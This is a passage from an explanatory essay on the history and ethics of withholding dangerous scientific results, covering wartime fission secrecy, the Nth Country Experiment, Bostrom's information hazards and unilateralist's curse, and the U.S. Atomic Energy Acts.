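| Material | Wartime capture value | Corrected capture value | Impurities as boron, parts per million by mass |
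|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from low-boron Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

At 7.7 millibarns, the Siemens graphite was only just inside Höcker's limit, and a reactor built with it would have been impractically large.

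The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's test, Fermi measured the ash of graphite from the Speer company in Pennsylvania and was equally puzzled to find so little boron. Szilard guessed that the boron had evaporated, and Hanle made the same guess that spring. National Carbon, another graphite maker, had tested Speer's graphite for boron at Szilard's request, and one of its physicists dismissed the idea for much the same reason Bothe did. By February Szilard thought beryllium and heavy water were more promising. Without any contact, the two projects had met the same puzzle and reached the same explanation a few months apart, as the inevitability argument would predict.

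The Americans then found better coke, the carbon residue from which manufacturers make graphite. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited the graphite manufacturer Speer, whose petroleum coke came from a nearby refinery and contained exceptionally little boron. A test pile with Speer's graphite reached a k of 0.995 in May 1942, so close to 1 that a larger pile of slightly purer graphite would clearly work. National Carbon made this purer graphite in hotter furnaces, which drove out other impurities. The work had the highest priority in the American war economy. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940. After that, its graphite makers relied increasingly on coke from coal, which was dirtier and also in demand from the steel industry.

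### What publication would have changed

Park and colleagues mainly want to clear Bothe, but their evidence also bears on secrecy. Anderson and Fermi's secret value for carbon was 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Heisenberg had predicted in 1939. Park and colleagues think the Americans got it largely through errors in their method, since graphite as impure as theirs should have given a higher figure. When Fermi's group repeated the measurement in 1942, it got 4.9. Publishing the first result would have given the Germans a number they already had from theory. But a measurement by Fermi would have carried more weight, and might have sent them looking for boron a few months earlier.

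Despite the secrecy, German army reviewers acknowledged in February 1942 that Bothe's sample contained boron and that carbon's true capture value was probably lower. They still ruled out graphite because they thought it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. In the terms of the rule, s came soon after n, and h never came. On this evidence, keeping the graphite result secret achieved little or nothing.

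It is uncertain whether German industry could have made purer graphite. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied it for scientific purposes at any time, if anyone had asked. Heisenberg replied that the director was probably right and blamed bureaucracy. Park and colleagues suspect that the director was thinking of hotter furnaces, which remove metals but leave boron behind. Joos and Hanle had already tried and failed to remove boron from graphite by heating it, and the chlorine treatment that does remove it dates from 1947. This evidence supports their view, but few of Siemens's internal records are available, and a published American success with graphite might have led someone to ask the firm in 1940 whether it could supply a purer product.

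A paper on Fermi's April measurement might also have reached Berlin too late to affect the German army's choice of heavy water, which Popp and colleagues date to May 1940. But they also say that the army based this choice on Bothe's experiment, which he did not complete until January 1941, so at least part of their chronology must be wrong.

Germany faced other obstacles to building a bomb, whichever moderator it used. Popp and colleagues calculate that it produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single small American reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes. Heisenberg's last experiment, in 1945, used 1.4 tonnes of heavy water, but the first American heavy-water reactor had needed more than six. The German project cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the army's V-2 rocket program.

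McMillan and Abelson's report on neptunium, which slipped into print in June 1940, is a more direct test. According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists read it, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg's, understood from it that reactors could make a new element suitable for a bomb. The Germans therefore had the main idea of Turner's withheld paper within weeks of his writing it. Yet the German army's 1942 review, which drew on some 140 secret reports, cited no work on the new element. Germany had no working cyclotron, the kind of particle accelerator Americans used to make the first traces of plutonium, and the army showed little interest in building one. Withholding Turner's paper probably prevented little, since the published neptunium report apparently led to no German work on plutonium.

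Popp and colleagues consider the lack of any German counterpart to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function and what it would do, so officials had no basis for deciding to build one. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, disagrees about the scientists' efforts and maintains that in one sense they did try to build a bomb, working as hard as their resources allowed. But if Popp and colleagues are right, the British memorandum was the secret most likely to have mattered. Frisch and Peierls wrote it in only a few days, yet Germany produced nothing like it in five years. This counts against the strong form of the inevitability argument, because even an easy idea can go undiscovered if nobody looks for it.

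### Silence and spies

The Germans did remain ignorant of the Allied project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes questions that German intelligence sent in early 1945 to a radio station in America, not knowing that the FBI controlled it. The Germans asked where the Americans were making heavy water. By then the Americans had built huge graphite reactors to make plutonium, and whoever wrote the questions apparently didn't know about them.

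In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that physicists abroad had stopped publishing on fission, and that nobody had even cited his own discovery that uranium-238 sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a secret nuclear project, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. American censorship had hidden the results of the research but revealed that it was happening. Complete secrecy can therefore alert a government that had not been paying attention, as the French publication of 1939 did.

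Several people on the Allied side understood that journals could reveal a secret project. Peierls read German journals in the early years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme, because its leading physicists were publishing normally on other subjects. In 1944 Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project, could send false information to Berlin through captured agents. His security staff wanted to report that the Americans were doing nothing on atomic energy. As his biographer Robert Norris recounts in a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves chose to report a small effort by unimportant people, which he thought the Germans would find easier to believe. Continuing to publish harmless papers may be the safest course in a field where a rival expects to see publications.

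Spies then gave the Soviet Union much of what the journals had withheld. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist who worked with Peierls and later at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, reports that American officials and scientists had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date. Bad forecasting, and not only espionage, explains that four-year gap, since Houghton describes the American estimates as largely speculation, made with little information from inside the Soviet Union. Wellerstein also points out that what spies learn does not always reach the scientists who could use it.

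Espionage nevertheless weakens the case for secrecy, because a rival with good spies gets the result early while allies and most scientists at home go without it. Bush argued this in a September 1945 memorandum to President Truman, which Wellerstein quotes in his interview with Grace. Bush expected that under a closed system the Russians would learn a good deal from American science by spying, while the Americans would learn little from Soviet science. He also thought the real secret of the bomb lay mainly in "the details of construction" and the manufacturing processes, which journals would not have printed anyway.

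### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American government tested how well the remaining secrets of bomb design protected against the spread of nuclear weapons, which officials called the "Nth country problem" because they did not know which country would be next. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design centres, asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

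The three worked inside a weapons laboratory, so the organisers took care to keep hints from reaching them. Whenever the three needed an experiment or some of the calculations that a real country's support staff would have done, they sent a written request to a committee of senior staff, who replied in writing. The organisers feared leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", as quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records.

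The designers could have finished sooner with a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb. They chose the harder plutonium design, partly because it had more room for improvement and partly because they found it more interesting. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

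This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb could delay a capable state by at most a few years. It is much weaker evidence about 1940, because the designers knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists did not. They could also read twenty years of open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and use Livermore's computers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

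Nobody in the experiment built the bomb, either. Frank divided a new nuclear power's task into two problems, making the material and designing the weapon, and the experiment covered only the second. For the first, the report estimated that a plutonium reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff. A country that still lacked plutonium would have gained nothing from getting the design three years earlier, which is one reason states later put so much effort into controlling uranium and plutonium.

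### Skills that nobody writes down

Some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon never appears in a paper, so censors cannot withhold it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this case in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge. According to the National Security Archive's summary, weapons designers acquire many of their skills through practice and personal contact, and their judgement depends on review by experienced colleagues. Frank similarly told officials that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

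The Nth Country Experiment, in which three novices produced a credible design from books, shows that a plausible design on paper does not require tacit skill. It does not show how long the same three people would have taken to build the weapon. They never had to machine plutonium or make dozens of explosive charges go off together, and a committee of experienced designers stood in for the people who would have done the tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument covers making weapons as well as designing them, so the experiment tests only part of it.

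Tacit skill weakens the case for withholding papers, because a rival with all the published results may still need years to learn to use them. It also weakens the strong form of the inevitability argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft.

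### How much Szilard's campaign achieved

In 2015 Grace published a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that his efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation". She added that this may not have made much difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

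The newer work on graphite removes the best example of a delay caused by Szilard's secrecy. The other papers he helped to keep out of print are weak examples, since Heisenberg had his own reactor theory and von Weizsäcker had seen the possibility that Turner described. The campaign's admirers seldom mention that it may also have hindered the British. Weart notes that they followed French physicists who had escaped to England in regarding carbon as an unlikely moderator, and that the withheld American measurement could have changed their minds as well as the Germans'.

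Grace's words "in expectation" are still correct, however, because they refer to what Szilard could reasonably have predicted. In the spring of 1940 he could not have known that German graphite contained too much boron or that the German army would ignore plutonium. Even the Americans did not learn until 1942 how much depended on the coke. If German industry had had pure coke, Fermi's number might have saved Heisenberg many months. Szilard was right to take the precaution, although it probably delayed the German project very little.

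## How to weigh the publication of a dangerous result

The physicists of 1939 had no general theory of when to withhold a true result. Philosophers have since worked out parts of one, often using nuclear physics as their example. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only risk, so a result can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing. Bostrom thinks many such hazards are best ignored because the information does far more good than harm.

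### Ideas, data and the news that something works

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which a capable reader can develop without further help. Fermi's 1940 measurement of carbon was data, while Turner's suggestion that a reactor could make plutonium was an idea that would have helped any physicist who had the skill to pursue it but had not thought of it.

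Just knowing that something works can also help a rival. A government that knows an atomic bomb is possible can justify spending heavily on one, and its scientists know they are not attempting the impossible. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that such a bomb was possible, and no state could have used the weapon without revealing this.

Revealing that a dangerous result exists can help others find it, even if the details are withheld. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Taylor had disclosed only a rough list of ingredients and the fact that a simple design existed. One of the ingredients was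 plutonium, which Zimmerman could not buy.

Publishing can therefore do harm even if the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and a discussion of the most effective ones saves them the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Censorship can also draw attention, as when Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission.

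### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each tries honestly to judge whether publishing it would do more good than harm. The result becomes public if any one of them publishes, so the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

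If each of n parties would independently publish with probability p, each stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that someone publishes is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each party independently has a 10% chance of publishing (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five parties and about 65% with ten.

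Bostrom and colleagues model a group in which nobody is selfish or reckless. They assume that publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each party's estimate of V has a random error, is as likely to be too high as too low, and leads the party to publish if it is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single party publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

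### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning, although this may itself spread the dangerous information, and well-informed people often still disagree. Another, for a party that cannot consult the others, is to reconsider its estimate of the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, and raise its standard accordingly. In one worked case, where true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone scientist should publish whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of four scientists should publish only if their estimate is above 1.

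Scientists can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might hold a vote or follow an existing law or custom. Letting one member chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, decide would also remove the bias, though that person could still be mistaken. Fermi followed much the same policy in March 1939, when he told Szilard and Teller that he would accept the majority's wish although he disagreed.

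The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to five parties, each of whom independently misjudges the result 10% of the time.

| Rule for publishing | Chance of publishing a result that should stay secret | Chance of withholding a result that should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

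The bottom row shows the curse in reverse. When everyone must agree, the most pessimistic party can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule that lets any cautious reviewer stop a paper would therefore suppress many papers that ought to appear. However, scientists can publish a withheld paper later but cannot recall a published one, which is some reason to lean towards caution.

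All these figures depend on the parties making their mistakes independently. If all five make the same mistake, every percentage in the table becomes 10%, which removes both the curse and the advantage of voting. Scientists who read the same journals and trust the same senior colleagues probably fall between these extremes. Joliot, for example, got his picture of the competition in 1939 partly from Fermi, so it would have been wrong to count them as two independent votes.

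It is unclear who should vote on whether to publish. A poll of those able to publish leaves out the people the result might harm. It also leaves out anyone who avoided the research because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards publishing.

Another objection is that much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and acknowledge that following the principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest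 that scientists now need less encouragement to act alone, since their profession rewards originality and being first.

The post's examples are weaker evidence about dangerous research than they seem, because Schindler and Tubman were resisting people with opposed aims, whereas the model describes people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Still, the objection shows that the principle should not become a general rule of obedience. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests a sensible limit. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguard exists, especially with new technologies and with small risks of enormous harm.

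### How well the curse fits 1939

In 1939 fission was new, and no institution was responsible for its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised that year that fission could produce an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet until war broke out, then confided in other scientists. Bostrom and colleagues write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project, but this overstates his part, since George Thomson had already warned the British government in spring 1939.

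Joliot is a better example. By early April, most of the physicists Szilard's friends had approached were willing to withhold their results, so a vote among them would probably have favoured secrecy. But Joliot could end that secrecy alone. His refusal to join the pact also worked as a veto, because the pact needed every laboratory.

In other respects the model fits this case badly. Few laboratories were measuring the neutrons from fission at the time, and if three parties each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is only 27%. The secret got out because Joliot was quite likely to publish, partly because his team wanted credit and money for its research. The model assumes that everyone is pursuing the common good. Its advice to correct for optimism does little for a laboratory that expects to lose its funding if it waits. Such a laboratory needs some assurance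 that waiting will not ruin it. The group that should decide is also hard to define, since German physicists could have made the measurement but Szilard would hardly have given them a vote.

Breit's committee of 1940 came closer to the proposed remedy, since authors kept their own opinions but left the decision to a group.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Such a committee still needs a way to decide which papers to withhold. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose comparing how much a publication would help people misuse the result with how much it would help others prevent misuse. They set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

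Publication helps attackers little if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. It also helps little if they cannot understand the result or lack the money, materials and skills to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new scientific insight helps highly capable groups, whereas computer code helps weaker ones who could not have written it from the paper.

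On the other side, publication helps defenders most if they did not already know about the danger and many people will work on a solution. An effective solution must also be possible, and it must be cheap enough for people to adopt. These last conditions explain much of the difference between fields:

- Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway, so disclosure often helps defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare the repair.
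- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.
- Research on how to make a dangerous virus may help doctors prepare if a vaccine is feasible. For some viruses, such as HIV, decades of work have not produced one.
- A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb, but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

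Shevlane and Dafoe qualify the nuclear example in a note, pointing out that a country may deter an attack by getting the bomb itself. The French neutron paper of 1939 offered no protection against a nuclear explosion, but it helped to start the British research. Whether that counts as defence depends on one's view of building an Allied bomb to counter a possible German one.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like their whole field to make, and reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. The question is useful for setting a journal's policy, because otherwise every laboratory can point to the others and none holds back. It is less help to a single laboratory whose rivals don't intend to wait.

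Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model. Both sides of the dispute over that decision had borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that a software update can't fix. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, and people can hardly stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI-generated material might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

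### Easy nukes

The worst case under this approach would be a discovery that anyone could use and nobody could defend against. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

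Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which Leo Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb can be made from simple materials such as glass and metal, and persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out and tell their friends. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the answer, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. Controls on materials, which have worked fairly well for uranium and plutonium, would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

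The example refutes the view that scientists should publish every true result, since almost nobody would want to print this one. But it also shows that restricting even the most dangerous research might barely reduce the danger. Even a short delay could save many lives, but only if people used it to prepare some other protection.

Bostrom generalises the example into his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He says nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

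A presumption of openness can hold despite this, if it means that scientists should publish unless they have a specific reason not to. Very few results resemble the easy bomb. Bostrom's earlier paper even gives a reason to keep exceptions rare: norms of honest inquiry are fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken them.

Recognising the exception in time is the harder problem. Nielsen writes that for most of his life he thought society should pursue basic science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications. He now doubts that this approach can work forever. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust, where fire is unknown and seems impossible. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a blaze that would burn across the planet. The basic science would then be the dangerous step, and restricting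 only its applications would come too late.

Since secrecy would fail against an easy bomb, Bostrom considers mass surveillance and stronger global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials intervene before anyone can finish a weapon. Strong global governance would prevent any state from opting out. He argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave them only hours or days to react. He also acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He doesn't decide whether the protection would be worth these risks.

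The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He warned that "bad cases make bad law", and that it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe under weak government against an unlikely catastrophe under strong government. Hanson also said that he had never seen data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, had looked and found no strong trend. This is a good answer to people who say that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose imaginary bomb appears suddenly, with no trend to give warning. Hanson's point about weighing is more damaging, because Bostrom gives a reason for mass surveillance without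 estimating the harm it would do.

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) treats the hypothesis as the most dramatic example so far of where an uncritical reliance on security thinking can lead. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that oppressive surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but even a few such people would matter if each could destroy a city.

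Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify and avoid the dangerous ones. Such a map would be a serious attention hazard, since it would show a malicious reader where to look, and its makers would have to decide whether to publish it.

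## State secrecy after 1945 and the case for openness

Breit's committee of 1940 could only ask editors to hold back papers. Over the next two years government bodies took over the job, first under civilian scientists and then under the army. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces compartmentalisation to the scientists, though physicists later blamed it on the generals. Under this practice, people saw only the secrets they needed for their own task. Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee adopted it in 1940. The committee's secretary later judged such rigid rules unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the armed services readier to trust academics with secrets.

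Wellerstein told Grace that even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war. Instead, Congress wrote secrecy into law in 1946, a year after the army had released much of the physics.

### What the Smyth Report disclosed

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Groves authorised publication of Smyth's official history, the Smyth Report. Smyth disclosed that carbon absorbs fewer neutrons than physicists had supposed, the finding that Szilard had pressed Fermi to keep secret in 1940. He also reported wartime interest in plutonium, a British judgement that diffusion could probably separate uranium-235, and a navy contract for separating it with centrifuges.

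Officials could accept these disclosures because they thought the valuable secrets now lay in engineering. According to a Los Angeles Review of Books review of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, Smyth could give physicists much of the credit for the bomb because physics had become so unimportant to the remaining secrets. When President Truman announced the bombing, he had likewise named the sites of the secret plants and described the scale of the work, but refused to divulge "the technical processes of production". Even so, a history of which methods looked promising can help a rival avoid some dead ends. Germany had given up on graphite, and after August 1945 no government had any reason to repeat that mistake.

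### The Atomic Energy Act

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist reports that legislators could not find a workable line between the two. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and news in early 1946 of Soviet spying made them more anxious. The restrictions in the final version, which became law on 1 August 1946, covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

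The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and generating power from it. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, decided it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Other government information becomes secret only when an official examines it and decides to classify it. Anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone originates it, and officials can only decide whether to declassify it. Lawyers and officials therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even to a private person who has never worked for the government or seen a government document. Quist points out that such a person could create Restricted Data and then have no right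 to possess it because they lack a security clearance.

The Act allowed people to think of such things but not to pass them on. A person who did so with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the country or help a foreign one faced up to ten years in prison. A physicist who published without such intent or reason appeared to commit neither offence, so it was unclear how far the Act bound an honest researcher working alone. The government has gone to court only once to enforce the category against an unwilling private party, a magazine, in 1979.

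Congress replaced the Act in 1954, after President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology with other countries. Restricted Data remained born secret, but the new law made it easier to release and use.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons information covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Test for release | Publication would not adversely affect defence and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" |
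| Review of what is secret | From time to time | Continuous |
| Reasons given for spreading information | Scientific progress | Also industrial progress and public understanding |
| Private companies | Access mainly for defence work | Access permits for civil uses, under a programme of 1955 |
| Other countries | No exchange on industrial uses until Congress found that safeguards existed | Exchange under cooperation agreements |

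Under the old test for release, any harm to security was enough to keep a document secret, however useful its publication might have been. The new test, which is still in the U.S. Code, rules out only "undue" risk, so officials can accept some danger in return for a benefit, as the third premise of the argument for suppression requires. Congress also stopped assuming that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs, and relied on safeguards to prevent reactors from being used for weapons. Quist thinks Congress implicitly accepted that some countries might use them that way anyway.

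### The case for classification

Defenders of classification mainly wanted to gain time. Truman said he was withholding the production processes while the government looked for ways to protect the country and the world from sudden destruction. By that reasoning, the secrets needed to last only until some protection existed.

They also argued that details remain worth protecting after everyone knows the principles. A government that knew from the Smyth Report that plutonium would work still had to build a reactor, extract the metal and shape it, and it might lose years on problems that American engineers had already solved. Critics usually cite the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Nth Country Experiment in reply, but most countries lack spies as good as the Soviet Union's, and the experiment covered only design. The main obstacle for most countries is producing the fissile material, so the case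 for classification is much stronger for enrichment and reprocessing than for bomb design.

Congress made the category so broad partly because weapons, power and basic science were hard to separate, and nobody could be sure at first what a new result would lead to. If officials had to identify a dangerous result before they could restrict it, the author might publish first. Under born secrecy, publication has to wait for the officials. The rule would have covered McMillan and Abelson's 1940 paper on neptunium, which they published without seeing its military importance.

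The weakness of this argument is that it relies on officials to release harmless information, which they have little incentive to do quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission recognised this problem. *Control of Information*, an account of its early policy, calls for protecting critical information but warns of "the dangers of security blanketing" and says that the Commission must make the rest public. Even so, officials may lose their careers for releasing the wrong document, and they seldom hear complaints about withholding a harmless one because the people who could have used it do not know that it exists.

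### Oppenheimer on the value of knowledge

In a speech to scientists at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer argued that secrecy attacked "the very root of what science is" and the purpose it serves. He said the scientists' complaints about control had often stayed on "a rather low plane". They had objected that secrecy was inconvenient, but he thought scientists should be willing to put up with any inconvenience. The laboratory republished the speech in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*.

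Oppenheimer reasoned that nobody can be a scientist without believing that learning is good and that knowledge of the world, with the power it brings, has intrinsic value for humanity. A scientist must also believe that sharing this knowledge with anyone who is interested is of the highest value, and must be "willing to take the consequences". In his view, treating future science as a danger that others must watch and manage meant rejecting the philosophy by which scientists live. He expected the peacetime benefits of atomic energy to be large but declined to rest his argument on them, and said that people who did so were trying to "wiggle out" of the problem.

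This describes the scientific vocation well, but it does not settle what a government should do. The consequences of publishing a weapon design would fall mostly on people who were not scientists and had not agreed to bear them. Oppenheimer had also just run one of the most secretive laboratories in the world during the war, so he must have thought in 1943 that other values could sometimes outweigh sharing. A general account of what scientists believe cannot establish whether those values still outweighed it in 1945.

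His practical proposals were more cautious than his principle, and he did not ask the United States to publish everything. He called secrecy an international problem that the Americans and the British should not settle by themselves. He suggested an interim arrangement: a joint atomic energy commission with real powers to develop peaceful uses, compulsory exchanges of scientists and students, and no bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control, followed in 1946.

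### Bohr's open world

Bohr worried more about secrecy's effect on relations between states than about its effect on science. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he published the memoranda he had been sending to American leaders since 1944. He had told Roosevelt that the bomb would give its owners a temporary advantage, but that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh this advantage once other states had the bomb too. He argued that only an agreement could prevent an arms race, and that no state would keep to one if it suspected others of building bombs in secret. Each state would therefore have to let the others inspect its laboratories, industry and military preparations. Bohr thought this was feasible because producing bomb material takes an unusual industrial effort that is hard to hide from inspectors with a right to enter.

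At first Niels Bohr expected openness to come as part of a treaty on atomic energy. When the negotiations failed, he concluded that openness had to come first, because governments that distrusted each other would never agree on controls. In 1948 he urged the American Secretary of State to offer full mutual openness. The United States was in a good position to make the offer, since it had the most valuable information to share. He argued that even a refusal would do some good, because a government that turned the offer down would seem to admit that its cause could not bear examination.

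Bohr conceded that all this "may appear utopian", and that openness would demand more of countries that had built new social systems in isolation. The obvious objection was that Stalin's government depended on concealment. An essay on Bohr in The New York Review of Books says he understood that an open world "would not be quite in character for the Soviet Union". He had therefore wanted to approach Moscow while it was still an ally, but by 1950 that chance had gone. Suvorov (1985) notes in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* that the letter did not appear in Russian until 1985. For 35 years, then, the shame Bohr hoped a refusal would bring could hardly have affected Soviet readers much.

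Later events partly support him. At the Open World Conference (2025), which took the letter as its theme, the physicist Frank von Hippel described how Evgeny Velikhov, a scientific adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, opened parts of the Soviet nuclear and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel credits this with helping to end the nuclear arms race. But it followed a change of leadership in Moscow, so it is better evidence that openness can build on a little trust than that it can create trust from nothing.

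Bohr seems to have asked for more than his argument needed. To check that a rival is not building bombs, inspectors must know what plants it has and what those plants produce, but they do not need its bomb designs. Bohr also wanted universal access to scientific discoveries, but a state could accept inspection and still keep the details of a weapon secret.

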